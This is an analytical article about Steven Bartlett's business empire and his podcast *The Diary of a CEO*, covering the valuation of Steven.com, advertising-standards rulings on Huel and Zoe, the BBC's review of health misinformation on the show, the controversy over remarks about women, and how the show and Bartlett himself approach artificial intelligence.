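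The Times described Flight Fund at its launch as a £100 million fund. It backs young companies in fields including health, biotechnology, blockchain and space. In May 2024, James Hurley, who had investigated the Social Chain valuation, reported in the same newspaper that the fund had kept potential investors "in the dark" by giving them too little information about its portfolio. Private funds often keep their holdings from the public, but potential investors have a much stronger claim to know what they would own. They would also want to know which of the companies Bartlett was promoting to his audience.

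In May 2025, Bartlett became a co-owner of Stan Store, an American platform where creators set up and run online businesses. That September, he took a stake in Ketone-IQ, an American drinks company.

Steven.com, the holding company for his media and creator businesses, raised money the following month at a $425 million valuation. Cobb (2026), in *Creatorverse*, named Slow Ventures and Apeiron Investment Group as the lead investors. On its web page *Operating System for the Creator Economy*, the company divides its work into creators' media, their communities and their products, all supported by its own technology. It expects creators who join for one service to go on to use the others.

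The round raised an eight-figure sum (at least $10 million), and Bartlett kept more than 90% of the company. The new investors therefore own less than 10%, and they put in less than $42.5 million if the valuation includes their money. Bartlett's share is worth more than $380 million at the same price, but the investors bought only a small part of the company, and he might not get that price for the rest.

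In September 2026, Steven.com and Authentic, an American group that owns more than 50 brands, launched a joint venture called OBSN, short for "Obsession". It offers creators investment and help with media, products and licensing, and runs a news and events business about the creator economy. Podnews' *Steven Bartlett and Authentic Launch ‘OBSN’ to Build the Next Generation* (2026), the companies' press release, quotes Bartlett as "aiming to deploy up to $400m in creator businesses over the coming years". That target is nearly as much as Steven.com's whole valuation, so most of the money would presumably have to come from Authentic, other investors or future profits.

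### How the podcast makes money

Bartlett told Fortune that the show's income comes from brand partnerships, products his business owns and manufactures, subscriptions, memberships and events. Sataua (2026) reported Bartlett's forecasts in *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone* but gave no breakdown by source, so it is hard to tell how far the business has moved beyond advertising.

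| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | Show's revenue, 2024 | Reported figure |
| $60m | Show's revenue, 2026 | Bartlett's forecast |
| $90m | Media company's revenue, 2026, including the show | Bartlett's forecast |
| $160m | Holding company's revenue, 2027 | Bartlett's forecast |
| $425m | Value of Steven.com, October 2025 | Price in an investment round |
| Up to $400m | Investment in creator businesses | Aim, with no fixed date |

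If the 2024 figure and the 2026 forecast are both right, the show's revenue will have tripled in two years, which is plausible given how much its YouTube audience has grown. Bartlett gave the 2026 forecasts in October, after most of the year's sales had happened, so they should be fairly reliable if he reported them accurately. The 2027 forecast is much less certain. If it covers the same businesses as the $90 million, revenue would have to rise by 78% in a year.

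The show would bring in two thirds of the media company's revenue in 2026. Most of Steven.com's income depends on one programme and its host, although the company presents itself as a business for creators in general. Its investors paid nearly $5 for each dollar of revenue forecast for the following year, while investors at The Social Chain AG's 2021 listing paid just under €2 for each euro of that year's sales. Media companies usually keep more of their revenue as profit than retailers do, which could justify some of the difference. But at that price, Steven.com's investors are also assuming that its growth will continue and that Bartlett will stay.

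Bartlett says he turned down a large payment from a company that wanted to distribute the show. The deal would have required 12 advertisements in the podcast, given him little say over which ones, and taken the show off YouTube. He told Fortune that 12 was four times as many as he has to run now. He calls companies that seek exclusive deals like this "fragmentation vultures" because he thinks they split up a creator's business and weaken the creator's hold on the audience.

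Refusing the offer can be defended on commercial grounds as well as on principle. The show's fastest measured growth has been on YouTube, and a viewer there may later buy one of Bartlett's products or a ticket to an event. A distributor that paid only for the advertising would have no reason to protect those sales. More advertisements might also drive listeners away, and a show with only three can be choosier about sponsors. Bartlett said he had approached the founders of about 70% of the podcast's partner companies himself. He does not appear to have disclosed who made the offer or how much it was worth, so it is impossible to work out what the refusal cost him.

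### Jewellery, Huel and Zoe

Bartlett's businesses benefit from his reputation as a judge of other people's companies, and he sometimes owns part of what he recommends. The first public problem, a small one, came in 2022, when he wore jewellery on *Dragons' Den* from a brand he was promoting on social media. The BBC said it had reminded him of its guidelines on presenters' commercial activities. Bartlett called the incident "a genuine oversight on my part" and took the posts down.

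The same year, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on whether UK advertisements are honest and clearly labelled, upheld a complaint about a Huel advertisement in *The Diary of a CEO*. About 31 minutes into an episode heard in March 2022, a page-turning sound played and Bartlett said, "Quick one." He then praised several Huel flavours, said "Back to the podcast", and the sound played again. The episode's description named Huel as a sponsor and linked to its shop.

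Huel said this was not an advertisement because, although it paid Bartlett, it had no control over what he said and he earned no commission when listeners bought through the link. Bartlett made the same points about control and commission, but he defended the segment as a properly marked advertisement. He said the page-turn, the opening and closing phrases and the change of tone set it apart, and that his listeners already knew about the relationship.

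The ASA found that the segment broke the rules that advertisements must be obviously identifiable and make their commercial intent clear. It considered the sound of the page turning easy to miss and Bartlett's tone much the same as in the rest of the show. He was also a non-executive director of Huel, so the relationship went beyond sponsorship. Regular listeners might well have understood the signals, as he argued, but first-time listeners had no reason to. By the time of the ruling, he had changed the opening to say that Huel sponsored the podcast. The ASA told both him and Huel to label such segments clearly in future.

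The two rulings of August 2024 concerned complaints that Facebook posts for Huel and Zoe quoted Bartlett praising the products without mentioning his financial interest. Nobody disputed that the posts were advertisements, because the companies had paid to show them. One of the Huel advertisements quoted him calling its Daily Greens drink "Huel's best product". In the Zoe advertisement, he urged people to try the product because "It might just change your life."

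Huel replied that people assume a celebrity in an advertisement has some kind of commercial relationship with the company. It added that it had announced Bartlett's investment publicly and that the press had covered it. Zoe made a similar argument and warned that requiring more detail would affect many other brands and influencers, for whom the label "#Ad" had been enough.

The ASA accepted that some people would suspect a commercial relationship with Huel, but thought many would not realise that Bartlett stood to gain from the company's performance. It noted that on *Dragons' Den* he gives opinions on businesses and does not invest in most of them. It added that the wording of the Zoe advertisement resembled an independent customer's review. The two Huel advertisements and the Zoe advertisement all broke rules 3.1 and 3.3 of the advertising code, which forbid misleading people, including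 by leaving out information they need to make a decision.

Unlike a celebrity on a fixed fee, a shareholder can profit from every extra customer. Adding the words "investor" or "director" to the posts would have taken almost no effort. The companies' strongest point is that people already discount paid praise, and some might even trust an investor more because he has risked his own money, but that is a reason to tell them about the investment. The regulator addressed both rulings to the companies, which had published the advertisements, and did not find that Bartlett himself had broken the code.

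A few weeks later, Zoe quoted Bartlett again in an advertisement, seen in September 2024, that had him describing its Daily30+ supplement as "just real food", with "No ultra-processed pills". A professor of nutrition complained, and in May 2025 the ASA ruled that the advertisement was misleading about how processed the ingredients were. The supplement contains nutritional yeast flakes and chicory root inulin, a fibre that manufacturers extract in several industrial steps. Zoe answered that these were a small part of a mix of 32 foods and that "ultra-processed" has no single accepted definition. The regulator agreed about the definition, but judged the claim by how ordinary consumers would understand it. It later reworded the ruling but kept the decision.

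City AM's *Zoe advert featuring Steven Bartlett banned for being ‘misleading’* included a statement stressing that Bartlett had not posted the advertisement, that it had not appeared on his channels and that the ruling was directed only at Zoe. These points concern who published the claim, which was still a quotation from Bartlett. The article also reported that he had stepped down from Huel's board earlier in 2025 but remained an investor.

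## Accuracy, criticism and artificial intelligence on the show

The ASA can rule on advertisements in *The Diary of a CEO*, but no regulator oversees the conversation. Ofcom enforces rules on accuracy and impartiality for British broadcasters but does not cover podcasts. Checking what guests say is therefore up to the show and to journalists. In December 2024 the BBC World Service checked guests' claims in the show's health episodes.

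### The BBC's count of health claims

Bartlett turned increasingly to health from about mid-2023. The BBC's *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* examined the 23 health-related episodes released between April and November 2024 and identified 15 that contained potentially harmful claims. The BBC checked those 15 with four specialists: David Grimes, who researches cancer at Trinity College Dublin; Heidi Larson, a professor who studies public confidence in healthcare; Partha Kar, a diabetes adviser to the NHS; and the surgeon Liz O'Riordan. The 15 episodes averaged 14 harmful claims each.

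That makes about 210 claims. The average for all 23 health episodes must have been lower, because the reporters had already set aside eight that raised no concern. If those eight contained no harmful claims, the overall average was about nine. Some later accounts confuse the two groups. The London Economic wrote that the BBC had analysed over 20 episodes and found an average of 14 claims in each, which would mean 322 claims across 23 episodes, about 50% more.

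The BBC defined a harmful claim as advice that could lead to worse health if someone followed it, but not all of its examples fit. One was the statement that Covid was an engineered weapon, which may put people off vaccines but isn't advice. The BBC also counted every claim equally, however serious, and its article describes only a handful of them. The figure of 14 is therefore rough, and the individual cases are better evidence.

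In October 2024, the cancer researcher Thomas Seyfried argued on the show for treating cancer with a ketogenic diet, low in carbohydrates and high in fat. He suggested that radiotherapy and chemotherapy lengthen patients' lives by only one to two months, and he compared modern treatments to "medieval cures". Bartlett did not react. Grimes told the BBC that doctors warn patients against restricting their diet during cancer treatment because it can make them very ill. Larson worried that such claims lead people to stop treatments that could save their lives.

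The BBC answered Seyfried with national statistics. Cancer survival in the UK has doubled in 50 years, and the American death rate from cancer has fallen by a third since 1990. Earlier diagnosis and less smoking also contributed to these improvements, so the figures don't quite prove him wrong. But the benefit of treatment varies enormously between cancers, and chemotherapy cures most men with testicular cancer even after it has spread. "One to two months" is therefore badly wrong as a general statement. Seyfried told the BBC that he stood by his claim.

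The other main case was an interview in July 2024 with Aseem Malhotra, a doctor who had become known during the pandemic for false claims about Covid vaccines. He called the vaccine a "net negative for society", although analysis by the World Health Organization shows that it saved many lives. This time Bartlett did comment, saying at the end of the episode that he wanted to "present some of the other side" because "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle". He added that the ideas of the suffragettes, Gandhi and Martin Luther King had once horrified people, and that an important idea should not be censored for upsetting people.

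The middle position is a poor guide here. Halfway between a vaccine that saved many lives and one that did more harm than good is a vaccine that made little difference, which is also false. The suffragettes were arguing about rights, whereas researchers can estimate how many deaths a vaccine prevented. Bartlett also did not address the BBC's complaint that he let such claims pass with little or no challenge. A host can air an unpopular view and still ask for evidence. Malhotra told the BBC he accepted that some people disagreed with him, but said this did not mean anyone had debunked his views.

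Flight Studio, as Bartlett's podcast company was then called, replied that the show was an open-minded conversation, that it offered guests "freedom of expression" and that it researched them thoroughly. It also said the BBC had reviewed a "limited proportion of guests" out of nearly 400. That is true, since 23 episodes are about 6% of 400, but the BBC was writing about the show's health coverage, not the show as a whole, and it had looked at every health episode from eight months. Researching a guest is also different from researching what the guest says, and Bartlett's briefing document is mostly about the guest.

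Cécile Simmons of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, suggested that the show turned to health because health videos with scary titles do well online and because Bartlett has invested in Huel and Zoe, whose founders have both been guests. The channel's monthly views rose from nine million to 15 million after the change, which fits the idea that such videos attract viewers, although the show was growing for other reasons too. Bartlett's investments are harder to connect to the worst claims, since neither Huel nor Zoe has anything obvious to gain from doubts about chemotherapy or vaccines.

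### The checks Bartlett described in 2026

By October 2026, Bartlett had a more practical answer. When the investigation came up on Fortune's news show, *Fortune Daily*, he said that someone with a medical PhD now worked full-time reviewing the health episodes, Sataua reported. The team adds context on screen and removes material it cannot adequately put in context. He said an independent review team now also fact-checks every episode.

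Removing a claim is the most effective of these measures, because nobody then has to correct it. People who only listen can't see on-screen context, and a written note in English may not help viewers of the dubbed versions much. All the checks take place after the recording, so they don't make Bartlett question a claim while the guest is there to answer.

This description of the system is Bartlett's own and does not establish how well it works. An outsider could test the system by repeating the BBC's exercise on health episodes released since the checks began. Ideally, the specialists would assess every one of these episodes, including those that look harmless, so that the average reflects all the health coverage.

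### The argument over women

In January 2026 the show faced criticism that medical review could not have prevented, over a discussion of falling birth rates. The discussion was part of Bartlett's last episode of 2025, a two-and-a-half-hour conversation about productivity and happiness with Chris Williamson, a former *Love Island* contestant who hosts the podcast *Modern Wisdom*. Bartlett asked whether birth rates were falling because people had more freedom.

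Williamson mentioned busy lives, contraception, women's financial independence and a growing "anti-family" message. His example of that message was Abigail Porter, an influencer known as the Girl With the List, who he said had written 350 reasons not to have children. He cited not being able to wear cute heels and having to miss brunch. According to Thred's *Has 'Diary of a CEO' flown too far to the right?*, he then said it sounded like "a really good idea that she's not a mother". Porter joked in response that 2026 would be the year she was blamed for the declining birth rate.

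Austin (2026), in *Two of the world's biggest podcasters went viral*, objected that Williamson had trivialised the decision by mentioning only those two reasons. She wrote that the women she knew talked about the cost of childcare, short parental leave in the United States and whether they would meet the right partner in time. She accepted that he had described some of the social causes fairly, and noted that Bartlett had asked why neither of them had children. But she thought two men in their thirties should have acknowledged that they have more time to decide than women do, and she suggested including a woman next time. Nine months later, Bartlett described his fact-checking on *Fortune Daily*, which Austin also presents.

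Others saw the exchange as a sign of where the show was heading. In The Cut, Bindu Bansinath asked whether the show had taken the red pill, internet slang for converting to anti-feminist beliefs. She wrote that some women felt let down because Bartlett "was supposed to be one of the good male podcasters", soft-spoken and a little like a therapist. A week later, Grazia examined the YouTuber Therese Lee's description of Bartlett as a "Trojan horse" for the manosphere, the loose network of websites and shows that promote hostility to feminism. Lee argues that his guests blame men's loneliness on women's freedom while he nods along, and that his gentle manner makes the idea more acceptable.

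That claim requires a pattern, which one exchange can't establish. Thred adds that Bartlett has interviewed significantly more men than women, but gives no numbers. It also mentions counterexamples, including an interview with Kamala Harris and a round table on women's health that made one Reddit user feel "so seen". Counting guests and topics by year would reveal whether the show has changed.

A spokesperson for Bartlett said that he does not adopt his guests' opinions and that the format is not meant to judge them. In the spokesperson's view, anyone who holds a host responsible for everything a guest says has misunderstood long interviews. Austin had asked only for a few obvious points and a woman in the conversation. Bartlett says the show now removes certain health claims, so it accepts some responsibility for what its guests say. It could reasonably treat a false statement about chemotherapy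 differently from an opinion about motherhood, but Williamson was partly making a factual claim about why birth rates are falling, and Bartlett could have asked him for evidence.

### How AI became a subject

The show was late to cover artificial intelligence. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's experimental division, first appeared in episode 101, but Bartlett steered him away from *Scary Smart*, his book on AI, and towards happiness. Jack Sylvester told the Podnews Weekly Review that the team thought then that "no one really cares about AI". Gawdat returned a year or two later to discuss it, and that episode did better than the first.

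*Scary Smart* came out in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between Gawdat's two visits, the public's interest probably changed much more than his message did. Of the show's three tests for booking a guest, he already passed the one for expertise, but the topic failed the other two, which were Bartlett's interest and the audience's. Rules like these make it hard for a show to warn people about something they are not yet worried about.

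Gawdat came back again in 2026, before the October release of his next book, *Alive*. The episode description on the podcast search site Podder calls him an "AI Expert". It says he will explain why artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, has already arrived, and why 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027. It also says the most dangerous thing about AI is the people in charge of it.

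Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, including that people might lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. On Xiaoyuzhou, a Chinese podcast app, the notes for his episode include the tag "AIDangers".

Other guests have been more worried about what AI does to people's lives. In an episode of 26 May 2025, Simon Sinek, a leadership writer and speaker, discussed whether AI might be the greatest threat yet to human connection. According to the description on Black Country Radio's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* page, he would explain how AI will create "a generation of helpless humans". John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician who defends Christianity in public debates, also warned about the rise of AI.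 Foley (2026) reported in *5 highlights from John Lennox on 'Diary of a CEO'* that his conversation with Bartlett covered Christ and transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond human limits.

These warnings need different responses. If Gawdat is right that the people in charge are the main danger, the remedy is mostly political, through better laws and closer supervision of the companies. Addressing Hinton's concern also requires technical research, because a well-meaning company could still build something it cannot control. Addressing Sinek's depends partly on how people choose to live. A listener could finish these episodes alarmed about AI but unsure which problem to tackle first.

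Fact-checking is also less useful for claims about AI than for claims about health. A reviewer can compare a claim about chemotherapy with trial results, but a forecast has no results yet. Whether general intelligence has arrived depends heavily on the definition. The jobs forecast at least has a date, so people will soon be able to check it. It is also a very large claim, since 30% of jobs in Britain alone would be about ten million. A host can help by asking how the guest arrived at the number and what would show that it was wrong.

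The same description says AI can give people "a 400-point IQ boost". IQ tests compare people with one another, and about two thirds score within 15 points of the average of 100, so a gain of 400 points has no meaning on that scale. Gawdat may have meant it as a figure of speech for how much more a person can do with AI, but the description presents it as something he explains.

None of this shows how the episodes affect listeners' opinions. Sylvester's remark that the later Gawdat interview did better refers to audience size, and people already worried about AI are probably more likely to click on a warning about it. To measure an effect, researchers would have to survey listeners' views before and after an episode and compare them with those of similar people who had not heard it. They would also need to repeat the survey months later, because an alarming interview may change people's answers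 for only a few days.

### Bartlett's own position on AI

His spokesperson has said that Bartlett does not adopt his guests' opinions, so inviting people who fear AI does not mean he shares their fears. He has taken his own position on creators' rights. In June 2025, The Times reported that he had warned YouTube over using creators' videos for AI.

The following month, Business Insider reported that he was using AI to make new podcasts hosted by a virtual version of himself. The two positions are compatible if his concern is who controls the material. Bartlett can agree to a copy of himself and earn money from it, while creators may have no say and get nothing when someone else uses their videos to train an AI system. A virtual host would also make Steven.com less dependent on Bartlett presenting in person.

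It fits awkwardly with Sinek's warning about human connection, which the show had released less than three months earlier. The show's AI dubbing is easier to defend because it lets people follow a real conversation in a language they understand.

Bartlett also invests in AI companies. His X profile, as copied on SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Steven Bartlett's profile on X*, describes him as an investor in about 100 companies and names six. AI is the main business of three of them. Groq designs chips for running AI models, while Lovable and Replit offer tools that build software from instructions in ordinary language. This is Bartlett's own summary. He gives no dates or amounts, so the stakes could be large or very small, and he doesn't say whether he invested personally or through Flight Fund.

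Warnings about AI don't obviously raise the value of these companies, so the investments poorly explain why Bartlett chooses guests like Hinton. The investments would matter more if a guest recommended AI coding tools, because listeners would then need to know that Bartlett could profit. The show already mixes its subjects with his business interests in other ways. The notes for the Hinton episode name two sponsors, Stan Store and Ketone-IQ, and Bartlett part-owns both.
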